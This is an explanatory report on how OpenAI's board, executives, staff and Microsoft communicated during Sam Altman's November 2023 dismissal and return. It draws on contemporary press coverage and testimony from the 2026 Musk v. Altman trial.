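# How OpenAI's communications handled the November 2023 board crisis and Sam Altman's return

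## What happened in those five days, and who could speak for OpenAI?

OpenAI is the San Francisco artificial intelligence company behind ChatGPT, the chatbot it released in November 2022. On Friday 17 November 2023 its board of directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in a short statement on the company's website. Nearly all of the staff then threatened to leave, Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues, and late the following Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Much of the dispute took place in public, through a blog post, a memo that reached reporters, an open letter and posts on X (formerly Twitter). More came out in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit by OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk that went to trial in Oakland in April and May 2026.

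### A nonprofit in charge of a company

The board could dismiss Altman without asking any investor because OpenAI's founders and executives had left the nonprofit's directors in charge of the whole organization. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose stated mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a "capped profit" company under the nonprofit's control that could raise money from investors but limited their returns. The directors' formal duty was still to the mission. In the statement that announced the dismissal, OpenAI (2023) described the nonprofit as "the overall governing body for all OpenAI activities" and noted that the independent directors held no equity.

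Microsoft was by far the largest investor. According to GeekWire, which went through more than 200 documents from the Musk lawsuit, Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and more than $12 billion in later rounds. In return for the first billion, it received exclusive cloud computing rights and a commercial license to OpenAI's technology. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, doubted at the time that the cap on profits would constrain anyone much, since it was larger than the value of most public companies. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, but it had a contractual right to approve "Major Decisions". GeekWire's examples of these are changes to the company's structure, distributions to partners, and a merger or dissolution. They do not include choosing the chief executive, and the board did not consult Microsoft before it fired Altman.

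Six people sat on the board that November. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, a co-founder and the company's president, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, also a co-founder, who was chief scientist. The others were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The bylaws allowed a majority of directors to remove any other director in writing, without warning or a formal meeting. Acting as that majority, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner removed Altman and took Brockman off the board the same day, leaving the four of them as its only members.

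Three other people were important in these events. The board named Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, replaced her two days later. Satya Nadella was and still is the chief executive of Microsoft.

### The sequence of events

Most of the private events in the table below come from the court documents behind GeekWire's account. Musk's side chose which documents to file as exhibits, so the record is partial, and it is fullest on Microsoft's dealings with Altman. The best guide to the public messages is the set of time-stamped headlines in The Information's *OpenAI's PR Challenge*. Each stamp shows when the news outlet published its item, somewhat after the message went out. All times are Pacific.

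| Date (2023) | Events | Messages that became public |
|---|---|---|
| Thu 16 Nov | In the evening the board tells Murati of its decision. | None |
| Fri 17 Nov | Murati warns Nadella 10 to 15 minutes before the board tells Altman, at noon. Staff attend an all-hands meeting at 2 p.m. By night Brockman and the head of research, Jakub Pachocki, have resigned. | The board's statement on OpenAI's website, from about noon. Brockman's timeline of the dismissal, on X by 9:30 p.m. |
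| Sat 18 Nov | Investors try to get Altman reinstated. Microsoft prepares a new subsidiary that could support him. | A memo to staff from Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, in the press by 10:58 a.m. |
| Sun 19 Nov | Shear replaces Murati as interim chief executive. | Nadella's post on X that Altman, Brockman and others will join Microsoft, in the press by 12:17 a.m. on Monday |
| Mon 20 Nov | Murati and Sutskever are among those who sign the staff letter. | The staff letter, in the press by 6:49 a.m. Sutskever's post on X regretting his part in the dismissal |
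| Tue 21 Nov | Altman and Microsoft executives discuss candidates for a new board by text message. | Late in the evening, OpenAI's announcement of Altman's return. Nadella's post on X welcoming the new board |

The agreement announced on Tuesday night took another week to finalize. On 29 November OpenAI published messages to staff from Altman and the new chairman, Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive. Altman was chief executive again, and Murati returned to her role as chief technology officer. Taylor, D'Angelo and the economist Larry Summers formed the new initial board, with a non-voting observer from Microsoft.

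### Whose voice was OpenAI's?

On the first day, the board appeared to speak for OpenAI. It governed the company, its statement appeared on the company's website under the company's name, and reporters treated the two as one speaker. O'Brien (2023), writing for the Associated Press, quoted the sentence about the board's loss of confidence in Altman and attributed it to "the artificial intelligence company". Fortune's story, *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO* (Robison, 2023), was timestamped 40 minutes after the board spoke to Altman and more than an hour before the all-hands meeting, so employees could read about the dismissal before their managers had gathered them to discuss it.

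The board had legal authority and the company's website, but it could not control what people inside the company said or did next. Its statement announced that Brockman would give up the chair but remain in his job, and he resigned within hours. It also expressed the utmost confidence in Murati and anticipated a "seamless transition" under her. But Fortune (2023) reported that she moved to rehire Altman while she was interim chief executive, and InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* listed her among the signatories of the staff letter, which called on the directors to resign.

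Murati has since described her position in stronger terms. The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati says she was not involved* (2024) quotes an internal message in which she wrote that she "fought the actions aggressively". She was responding to a New York Times report about her part in the events before the dismissal, and she had a reason to stress her loyalty. Her signature on the letter is better evidence because she signed while the outcome was still open. The text messages that lawyers produced at the 2026 trial are also better evidence. They show that Murati, whom the board had chosen to lead the company, was keeping Altman informed during his ouster. Fortune (2026) reported that when he asked her whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, she replied, "Sam this is very bad."

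The other executives had to explain a decision they had not made. Brockman wrote on X that, as far as he and Altman knew, the management team other than Murati had learned of the dismissal only after it happened. Lightcap's memo of Saturday morning fits that account. According to *OpenAI exec addresses CEO Sam Altman's firing in note to employees* (2023), he told staff that everyone had been taken by surprise and that he had spoken with the board many times to try to understand its decision. He still described the cause as a breakdown in communication and not malfeasance, so staff and reporters were getting an account of the board's reasons from an executive who was still asking the board what they were. That evening, Fortune (2023) still reported that the cause was unclear.

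The split may have reached the company's lawyers as well. In December 2023 Toner said that a company lawyer had tried to pressure her with what she called an "intimidation" tactic (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). This is only her account, and she had just lost her board seat. If it is accurate, a lawyer for the company was working against a director of the nonprofit that controlled it.

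By Monday, a phrase like "OpenAI declined to comment" had become hard to interpret. An Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) noted that OpenAI had declined the previous week to answer questions about Altman's alleged lack of candor. The refusal could have come from the board, which knew its reasons and chose not to give them, or equally from press officers who hadn't been told the reasons.

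### The communications operation

Those press officers worked for Hannah Wong. She had joined OpenAI from Apple in 2021 and built its communications function, according to Axios' *OpenAI comms chief Hannah Wong to depart the company* (2025). During her time there she oversaw media relations, internal communications, strategic messaging, social media, events and brand design. Her job therefore covered what the company told reporters and what it told its own employees, which were separate problems in November 2023.

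Her department was small, though the figure usually given for its size dates from a year before the dismissal. Axios' *OpenAI names Hannah Wong as chief communications officer* (2024) put the team at eight people when ChatGPT launched and at more than 50 by August 2024. The report closest to the crisis, Axios' *Scoop* (2024), said in March 2024 that the public relations team had doubled in size over the previous twelve months. If both reports count the same group, and if the team still had about eight people in early 2023, then between eight and sixteen people handled communications for a company of about 770 during the crisis. Both assumptions are guesses. It is clearer that the team had nobody in Washington, since Axios described one of the people hired by March 2024 as the company's first communications employee there.

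When OpenAI made Wong its first chief communications officer in August 2024, Axios wrote that she would "continue to report" to Altman. This suggests she already reported to him, but it is unclear since when. If she did in November 2023, her boss changed from Altman to Murati on the Friday and to Shear on the Sunday, and by the end of Tuesday Altman was on his way back. The board that appointed Murati and Shear had formal authority over all three. None of this shows who approved replies to reporters during those days, and neither Axios nor GeekWire reports it.

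Later arrangements don't fill the gap, because OpenAI has kept changing them. After Wong left at the end of January 2026, her interim successor, Lindsey Held Bolton, reported to the chief marketing officer. The top job was vacant for ten months, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI hires Uber President Jill Hazelbaker to lead communications*. Hazelbaker, whom OpenAI hired in November 2026, reports to Brockman, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘Most profound shift of our lifetime’*.

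The only evidence from the time of what Wong did during the five days is the name "Hannah" in Altman's message of 29 November, which OpenAI published. Altman listed seventeen members of the leadership team by first name, with "Hannah" fifth, and said that they were clearly ready to run the company without him. Hannah is almost certainly Wong, and the list indicates that Altman counted her among the company's leaders and was pleased with them as a group. He did not mention any statement she had written or any decision she had made. He said more about some others, praising Murati for her work "throughout all of this" and saying that several outsiders, including Taylor, Summers and Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb, had put their lives on hold to help.

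The larger claims about Wong came two years later, when she resigned. eWeek's *OpenAI Communications Chief Exits* (2025) called her "instrumental" in managing the crisis and "absolutely crucial" to it, without naming anything she did. The article also gets two dates wrong, placing her promotion four months before her departure instead of sixteen, and Murati's exit in 2025 instead of 2024. Altman and Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's chief executive of applications, issued a warm joint statement about Wong that month. The part Axios published credits her with shaping how people understand OpenAI and with making complex ideas clear, but does not mention November 2023. Wong may well have done a great deal in those five days, but departure notices are a poor source for what she did.

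At an industry event in August 2026, Wong described Altman as approachable and always willing to hear the communications team's opinion, and said she was glad to have had "that sort of relationship with all the leaders of OpenAI" (The National, *'Stop with the manifestos', OpenAI's former communications director says*, 2026). She was summing up about five years in the job. For five days in November 2023 those leaders were on opposing sides, and in her published remarks she does not say which of them she took instructions from.

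## Why did the board say so little about its reasons?

The board explained the dismissal in two sentences, in the third of the statement's seven paragraphs. It said Altman's departure followed "a deliberative review process by the board". The directors had concluded that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", that this had hindered them in their duties, and that they no longer had confidence in his ability to lead. The explanation is 45 words long, about half the length of the preceding paragraph on Murati's qualifications.

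The board did not give an example of anything Altman had told the directors or kept from them, or name a subject on which he had misled them. It also did not explain who had reviewed what, or over what period. The board's phrase "not consistently candid" could describe a chief executive who forgets to pass things on or one who conceals a fraud, and outsiders could not tell which the directors meant.

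Reporters took the board's phrase "deliberative review process" to mean an inquiry with findings. O'Brien wrote that OpenAI had pushed Altman out "after a review found" that he lacked candor, and The Information called it an internal review. Testimony at the 2026 trial described something less formal. Field and Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge, reported that the directors had not heard Altman's or Brockman's side, had not pulled either man's personnel file, and had taken no input from Microsoft, other investors or customers. "Deliberative" is fair, since Toner has said that the directors discussed replacing Altman for weeks, but "review process" was a generous description of what they did.

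Readers looking for a cause could find hints elsewhere in the statement. The board noted twice that Murati led the company's safety work, along with research and product, and mentioned her experience in AI governance and policy. In the last paragraph, it contrasted the company's "dramatic growth" with the directors' responsibility to advance the mission. Next to an unexplained dismissal, this was easy to read as a complaint that growth had outpaced safety, though much of it is ordinary nonprofit language and the directors may have meant nothing by it. At the staff meeting that afternoon, Sutskever spoke of ensuring that OpenAI builds artificial general intelligence that benefits all of humanity. According to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* (2023), some employees took this as a sign that the board thought the company was moving too fast. By 7:13 p.m., The Information was reporting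 that OpenAI's leaders had split over safety and that this could explain the abrupt departure.

### An announcement with little preparation

Field, in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (2026), reported that on Thursday 16 November all four directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and named Murati interim chief executive. Murati had less than a day's notice, and Microsoft had only a few minutes' warning, when she told Nadella. OpenAI published the statement within minutes of the call to Altman, about two hours before the staff met.

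Communications professionals immediately thought the dismissal looked rushed. Harihar, in *Executive communications lessons from OpenAI's firing of Sam Altman* (2023), wrote that it looked like "a very last-minute call", partly because Altman had been representing OpenAI at public events that week. The trial evidence does not support this view of the decision, but the announcement does look improvised. An OpenAI spokesperson did not immediately respond when asked what Altman had been less than candid about, according to an Associated Press story in the San Mateo Daily Journal. Microsoft "appeared caught off guard", according to Oreskovic (2023), in *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup*.

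Altman testified that he told the directors during his dismissal, "this is a terrible way to execute it", and that they answered that it was too late to stop, Lopatto reported for The Verge. Altman has a personal stake in the dispute, but his account fits the timing, since the statement was about to be published.

Harihar, an executive at a public relations firm, treated the episode as a failed "Friday news dump", the practice of releasing bad news as reporters leave for the weekend. The timing makes that doubtful, because noon in San Francisco is 3 p.m. in New York, when the stock market is still open and newsrooms are full. The directors may have acted as soon as they could after they signed the papers.

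### The messages that followed

The next official explanation came in Lightcap's memo on Saturday morning. Axios' *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (2023) printed it in full and described the board as "mum" since midday on Friday. Besides malfeasance, Lightcap ruled out "anything related to" the company's finances, business, safety, security or privacy practices. That left a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board as the only explanation.

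Lightcap's Saturday memo is literally compatible with the reasons the board implied on Friday, although Harihar thought they seemed at odds. A chief executive can keep things from his directors without stealing money, breaking the law or running unsafe systems, and Lightcap kept the directors' central point that the problem was communication. But the board had accused Altman of a lack of candor, while Lightcap described a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board, which could have been the fault of either.

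The memo also ruled out explanations that people had been guessing at since Friday, such as a financial scandal, a data breach or a dangerous model. Lightcap had no explanation to offer beyond a communication problem, which seemed a minor reason to fire a famous chief executive without warning.

His list has mostly held up. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal, and Fortune (2024) reported that the firm attributed it to a loss of trust. Taylor, the new chairman, later said the review had found that the decision was not based on concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or the company's finances. But the list was too broad in ruling out "anything related to" safety practices. Toner has since said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so her complaint about his honesty also concerned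 safety.

On Saturday night Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, sent staff another memo, saying OpenAI was "optimistic" that Altman and Brockman would rejoin the company (Oreskovic took this from a report in The Information). So within a day and a half of the board's statement, one senior executive had described the cause to employees without blaming Altman, and another had written to them expecting the board to reverse its decision.

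The directors did not put their case to employees in writing until Sunday night, when Toner posted a company-wide Slack message announcing that Shear would be interim chief executive. Field quotes a board statement from that Sunday, which is probably this message or something sent with it. The directors called the dismissal "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI". They said "Sam's behavior and lack of transparency in his interactions with the board" had undermined their ability to supervise the company. The statement was blunter than Friday's and tied the dismissal more closely to the mission, but it still included no examples. Murati texted Nadella that she was "not putting [her] name on this", which Field takes to mean this statement.

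Shear's first public post made things worse for the board that had just appointed him. Harihar quotes him as writing that "the process and communications around Sam's removal has been handled very badly" and that this had seriously damaged trust. According to Platformer, Shear also wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. By Monday morning, employees had heard several possible reasons ruled out but little about the actual cause beyond a charge of poor transparency.

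### What the directors have said since

Toner has given the fullest account of the board's thinking, first on a podcast in May 2024 and then in testimony for the Musk lawsuit. On the podcast, she said that the board had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She also said that the directors told almost nobody except their lawyers because they were certain that Altman would "pull out all the stops" to undermine them if he had any inkling of their plans.

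That is a reasonable explanation for the lack of warning. If Altman was likely to fight, telling Microsoft on Thursday would have been a serious risk, because Nadella was his closest business ally. But it cannot explain the board's silence after noon on Friday, because Altman knew by then that he had been fired.

A second explanation covers the days that followed. In 2025 Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal published a detailed account of the dismissal, which the blogger thezvi summarized in *OpenAI #12*. According to this account, much of the board's information came from Murati, and the directors stayed quiet largely to protect her. The evidence was hard to publish without exposing someone, because Sutskever had set out the complaints to the other directors in a 52-page memo supported by screenshots, many of them from Murati. She was now the interim chief executive and worked every day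 with Altman's friends. Thezvi, who believes that Altman deserved to lose his job, points out that protecting Murati doesn't explain why the directors withheld their reasons from Murati herself when they asked her to take over.

The directors did eventually tell Murati their reasons. She wrote in a text to Altman that weekend, quoted by Field, that they had "walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you". By then she was working to bring him back.

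Toner's testimony suggests that each side was waiting for the other to make the case. She said Murati did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. Toner thought Murati herself could do that, by telling her colleagues how much her conversations with the directors had influenced their decision. Murati had been watching to see which way the wind would blow, Toner said, and "she didn't realize that she was the wind". If this is right, the long paragraph about Murati in the statement was part of the board's argument. The directors were counting on her reputation to persuade employees who had no other reason to accept the decision, but they do not seem to have secured her agreement. Murati remembers it differently. In her deposition, as Robertson, Lopatto and Field reported for The Verge, she said that the board "had not followed a process that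 could be trusted" and had not been transparent about the firing. The two accounts are compatible, though both women have reputations to protect.

The case against Altman was also hard to put in a press release. Toner testified that the directors acted on a "pattern of behavior" and not on any one act. On the podcast she said that Altman could always offer an innocent-sounding explanation for any individual incident, and that she still could not share all of the examples. Any single example would therefore have looked weaker than the whole pattern. The response to the podcast supports this. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* examined her claims one at a time, and others responded to her ChatGPT story by pointing out that OpenAI had treated the launch as a minor research preview. In November 2023 Altman's supporters would have done the same within hours, before a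 much larger audience.

The evidence on legal advice is thin. Toner said in December 2023 that the company lawyer she accused of intimidation had told her she would breach her fiduciary duties if she did not resign at once, because the firing might bring the company down (Fortune (2023)). That warning would give a director good reason to choose her words carefully, but Toner described pressure to resign, not advice to keep quiet. It is unclear what the board's own lawyers recommended. AIChief's *Still Watching Tasha McCauley's Deposition?*, a brief rewrite of a Verge post, calls the board's legal guidance poor but adds that the evidence had not settled whether the directors took any, so it is not much help.

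The directors may also have kept quiet because they were negotiating. When Murati told Altman that the board was set on his leaving, he asked her why they had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". If he was reporting their position correctly, publicly listing his failings would have wrecked the talks. Toner did not give this reason; it is an inference from Altman's text.

None of these explanations fully accounts for the directors' reluctance to explain the firing in private. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of Hagey's account, Murati and other executives told the board in one meeting that the executive team would quit unless the directors explained the firing or resigned within 30 minutes. The directors were still reluctant to explain. Fear of a public quarrel is a weaker reason for silence in a closed meeting with the people who ran the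 company, although the directors could assume that Altman would hear anything they said there.

### What the board could have said instead

Several critics faulted the board's communications, and little of their criticism depended on whether they thought Altman should go. Nadella, whose company had a great deal of money at stake, testified in May 2026 that the old board's handling of the firing was "amateur city" (GeekWire). In Marketing-Interactive's *Why OpenAI's comms strategy was a tragic fail* (2023), the consultant Lars Voedisch argued that silence leads to confusion and speculation. He granted that a decision like this leaves little time to prepare, but advised having at least a rough plan, aligning what employees and the public hear, and giving staff answers in stages as they become available. Two months after the dismissal, the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) still called the reasons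 for the clash "speculative and vague".

Some of this advice doesn't apply after Friday, because it assumes that OpenAI was still a single organization that could agree on a message. No press office could have aligned Lightcap's memo with the views of directors he was still questioning. The advice does apply to Friday's statement, which the directors controlled and had at least a night to improve.

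The board could have written a fuller statement without using Murati's screenshots. The directors had themselves witnessed some of what they later complained about, including the ChatGPT launch and Altman's failure to tell them that he owned OpenAI's startup fund. Shivon Zilis, a former director whom Musk's lawyers called to testify, supported their complaint about the launch, saying that the "entire board had voiced extreme concern" about it (Robertson and colleagues). The board could have named two such subjects, explained that four directors had weighed the matter for weeks, and promised an outside investigation with a date for its report.

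Altman would have disputed each item in such a statement, and a public charge about his financial interests might have led to a lawsuit and alarmed investors. The ChatGPT example would also have embarrassed the directors, since the launch was a year old and people would have asked why they had waited. Being more open about their priorities might not have helped either. In her December interview, Toner defended the view that even OpenAI's destruction might "align with the mission" (Fortune), which was unlikely to reassure employees whose jobs depended on the company.

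A private briefing on Friday afternoon would have been less risky than a public explanation. Altman already knew he had been fired, so the directors no longer needed to keep the decision from him, and they could have given senior executives and Microsoft first-hand examples of his conduct. Some of the details would have leaked, and the briefing might not have changed anyone's mind. But Lightcap could then have written about the board's reasons on Saturday, instead of only listing what they were not. Nadella testified that he never got a specific explanation beyond the line about candor in the public statement.

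## How did Altman, OpenAI's staff and Microsoft argue for his return?

Altman did not defend himself in public on Friday, the day the board fired him. He wrote on X that he had loved his time at OpenAI, most of all working with "such talented people", and that he would "have more to say about what's next later". The post, printed in full in *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman* (O'Brien, 2023), did not mention the board or its charge that he had not been candid. It read like a farewell and may have been one at the time. On Saturday afternoon, as investors pressed for his reinstatement, The Information reported that he was also discussing a new AI venture.

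Brockman gave reporters more detail. He first posted the message he had sent to employees, which said, "based on today's news, i quit." Later on Friday night he described the firing. The directors had asked Altman to join a video meeting at noon, held without Brockman, where Sutskever had told Altman that he was fired. Soon after, in a separate call, Sutskever told Brockman that he had lost his board seat. Brockman wrote that he and Altman were "shocked and saddened".

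For a while, Brockman's account was the only detailed one. The board had offered two sentences of explanation, while Brockman gave the time of the meeting, a list of who was in it and the name of the director who did the talking. He did not address whether Altman had misled the directors, so readers learned nothing new about why the board had fired him, which suited Altman. In the headline of O'Brien's Fortune story, Brockman accuses the board of "going rogue", which is stronger than anything the story quotes him as writing.

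Over the weekend, employees also began to campaign for Altman's reinstatement. According to Field, hundreds posted hearts online in support, and many posted the sentence "OpenAI is nothing without its people." Fortune (2024) called this the company's unifying motto at the time and noted that Murati had shared it too. Anyone could post it without taking a position on Altman's honesty, which probably helped it spread. It also carried a hint of a threat that employees could leave.

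### The staff letter

On Monday morning employees made the threat explicit. Their letter told the directors that the way they had removed Altman and Brockman had "undermined our mission and company". *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* quotes their further complaints. The employees wrote that the directors had replaced Murati within two days, "against the best interests of the company", and had told executives that letting OpenAI be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". They called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and said they lacked "competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees". The staff thus responded to the board's doubts about Altman's fitness to lead by criticizing the directors' own conduct and competence.

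In the letter, employees demanded that every current director resign and that the board appoint two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor". They also called for Altman and Brockman to be reinstated, PYMNTS reported. Their threat was less firm than the headlines suggested, because an employee could sign without quite promising to leave. The signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft, and then that they "will take this step imminently" unless the board gave in.

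The threat to leave was believable because the staff had another employer to go to. The letter referred to a "newly announced Microsoft subsidiary" and said Microsoft had assured the staff that it had jobs for all of them. Nadella's post a few hours earlier had promised only a "research team" led by Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues". Whoever drafted the letter had apparently heard more from Microsoft than Nadella had published.

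The letter's sentence about destruction came from a tense meeting between the directors and the executives. Sutskever, who was there, testified that the executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. Toner answered that it would be consistent, and Sutskever thought she had put it even more directly than the letter did. She defended the idea in her interview that December. Her position is coherent for a director of a nonprofit whose charter puts its primary fiduciary duty to "humanity" (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*). But the letter quoted her conclusion without the exchange that led to it, and employees read it as a statement about their own jobs.

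Press counts of the signatures differ because the number grew quickly. On Monday, Reuters' *OpenAI staff threaten to quit unless board resigns* (2023) reported about 500, besides Murati, Sutskever and Lightcap. By Tuesday, at least 725 of roughly 770 employees had signed, according to Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023). Field gives a later figure of more than 750, or about 97 percent of the staff.

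Altman knew about the letter before the board received it, and he texted Murati that weekend to ask whether it was time to send it. She answered that it "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and only wanted to keep his "hand" off artificial general intelligence. The employees' ultimatum and Altman's negotiations were connected, but the texts do not establish that he wrote the letter or recruited signatories, and hundreds of people plainly had their own reasons to sign.

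### Why so many people signed

Some employees supported Altman before the letter. In an email to colleagues that weekend, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote that a "whole horde" of OpenAI employees had contacted Altman and Brockman to pledge loyalty and say they would resign (GeekWire). Scott favored Altman and was probably repeating what Altman's side had told him. But his email was private, and several researchers had already resigned by Friday night, when they had no Microsoft offer to fall back on.

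Employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back. OpenAI was preparing to let them sell some of their shares to investors, and a collapse would have ended the sale and made their remaining shares close to worthless. Employees knew roughly what their shares were worth, though they could not have known Microsoft's estimate of the cost of absorbing the team. Nadella later confirmed in a deposition that the estimate was roughly $25 billion, enough to match pay and unvested equity. That averages about $32 million for each of 770 people, although the real amounts would have varied enormously.

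The staff's financial motives are hard to separate from their conviction, because employees who admired Altman and those who wanted to sell shares would all have wanted the company to survive. By Monday, his return looked like the quickest way to save it. Microsoft's offer of jobs also made it fairly safe to sign the letter threatening to quit, since quitting no longer meant unemployment.

According to the blogger Zvi in *OpenAI #8*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, did not sign the letter and has said that colleagues felt pressure to sign it. Aschenbrenner agreed that the board should have resigned, but objected that the letter did not call for an independent replacement. This is odd, since the letter asked for two "lead independent directors", but he may have meant independent of Altman. His account alone can't show how many colleagues signed reluctantly, but the timing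 suggests that some probably did. More than 200 people added their names after the first 500, and anyone who still hadn't signed by Tuesday was in a small minority at a company that Altman might soon run again.

The first 500 signatures are therefore better evidence of what employees wanted than the last 200, but even those mainly show that the staff would not work for this board. Few signatories had seen the complaints against Altman, so we can't infer much from their support about whether the complaints were true.

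### Murati's two positions

Murati was one of the few who had seen them, and Field reports that she was the first signatory of the letter, which cited her own replacement as a grievance. She had criticized Altman for more than a year. In a document dated September 2022, apparently shared with him, she wrote that "constant panic" around projects and goals "generates chaos and churn", and asked him to bring his concerns to her directly. By the autumn of 2023 she had supplied many of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo. Within days of Altman's dismissal, she was working to reverse it.

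Murati and Altman worked closely together, exchanging 78 texts in 14 hours. He told her that D'Angelo was trying to get the board to agree on a "configuration", and that he and Nadella had answered that it "doesn't work" and that they needed to prepare "for plan b". She told him that the directors wanted a new chief executive in place that night, described Shear as "rando twitch guy", and said she was "hoping Satya can help undo this". Field dates her "very bad" reply to about 2:30 on Monday morning. That must be Universal Time, or close to it, because Murati was still breaking the news about Shear, and *OpenAI names Twitch cofounder Emmett Shear new interim CEO* (Robison, 2023) reported his appointment before 9 p.m. on Sunday in San Francisco. On that reading, the texts about the letter also date from Sunday, and employees had a draft before Shear's appointment and Microsoft's offer gave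 them their last two arguments.

Murati was also lobbying Microsoft. She texted Scott that they were "close to having the board resign" and that Sutskever had "signed our petition". She asked Nadella for a public statement supporting the OpenAI team because, she said, it was important not to "lose researchers to Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk, who had started his own AI company that year.

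Murati says she acted because the company was in danger. She testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). In June 2026 she told a Bloomberg conference that the company would have "imploded" without her involvement (The Next Web's *Mira Murati resurfaces after 18 months with a warning about AI governance*). A Chinese summary of Bloomberg's report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), adds that she felt she had to act quickly once she realized how catastrophic the board's decision could be. She conceded that she should have pushed for more information, a better transition plan and more transparency. She avoided a question about whether she still trusted Altman.

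Her account is plausible as far as it goes. She described her complaints as "completely management related", and someone can want a chief executive to manage better without wanting him fired overnight. She also did not claim that his return had solved anything, and testified that he kept delaying decisions and telling people what they wanted to hear. She seems to have changed her mind about the firing, if she had ever supported it, but kept her opinion of Altman.

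Toner said that after the firing Murati was "strikingly unsupportive," "remarkably passive," and "totally uninterested" in explaining her own part in it to her team. "Passive" is hard to reconcile with the texts, which show Murati was active on the other side. The rest of the criticism is stronger. Employees saw the board's chosen successor at the top of a letter against the board and would naturally have concluded that she thought the case against Altman had no merit. She could have told them that she shared some of the concerns and still wanted him back. That would have been awkward, and she might have lost his trust, but the staff would have better understood what they were signing.

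### Sutskever changes sides

Sutskever's reversal was more public. On Monday he wrote on X, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions", and added that he had never intended to harm OpenAI and would do everything he could to reunite it. He also signed the letter, which demanded that every director resign, including him. Brockman's account had made Sutskever the director most publicly associated with the firing, so his change of sides was especially damaging to the three remaining directors.

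Sutskever's post did not withdraw the accusation. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that at the trial he confirmed his memo had accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", and said he later signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed. He had misjudged the staff, and said in earlier testimony that he had not expected them to "feel strongly either way". He had also been "very unhappy" that weekend about a proposal, which soon lapsed, for OpenAI to merge with its rival Anthropic under Anthropic's leadership. He recalled that the other directors were much more open to the idea. By Monday, staying with the board could have meant losing the company through either its collapse or a merger.

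Outsiders could not have known any of this. They saw the chief scientist, who had helped fire Altman, apologize and ask for him back. Many must have assumed he no longer believed the charge.

### Microsoft's public and private messages

Microsoft began by backing the board's choice. *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (Nadella, 2023) contains the company's first statement, from Friday, and two later ones. In the first, Nadella wrote that Microsoft had a long-term agreement with "full access to everything we need" and remained committed "to Mira and the team". He did not mention Altman. The statement was mostly for customers, who had heard more than 100 product announcements at a Microsoft conference that week and might have wondered whether the products still had a future.

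In private, GeekWire reports, he texted Altman at 7:42 on Saturday morning, "I have one idea." By that evening Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had the papers ready for a new subsidiary called Microsoft RAI Inc., with RAI short for "Responsible Artificial Intelligence". The company could file them as soon as the state office opened on Monday, and then use the subsidiary to "support Sam in whatever way is needed". Altman replied to the plan, "kk." Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026) shows that Scott was helping Microsoft's communications chief with a timeline of the firing the next morning.

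In the second statement, late on Sunday, Nadella said he looked forward to "getting to know Emmett Shear", OpenAI's new chief executive, and was "extremely excited" that Altman and Brockman were joining Microsoft. He was in effect welcoming Shear while hiring the people Shear most needed to keep. This made sense for Microsoft, which would keep its partnership if OpenAI held together and have the team if it broke up. In his deposition, Nadella said that hiring them was "definitely not my preferred thing", but that the worst outcome was everyone going to "our competition".

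Many readers took the hiring as settled. Meyer (2023) wrote in *OpenAI implosion provides high drama* on Monday morning that Altman and Brockman "now work for Microsoft". In a Bloomberg interview later that day, Nadella would not say whether Altman was technically an employee. "Irrespective to where Sam is, he is working with Microsoft," he said, according to Jones. He said Microsoft would "definitely want some governance changes" at OpenAI, and that "surprises are bad". The only cause he could cite for the firing was a "breakdown in communications", the explanation in Lightcap's memo.

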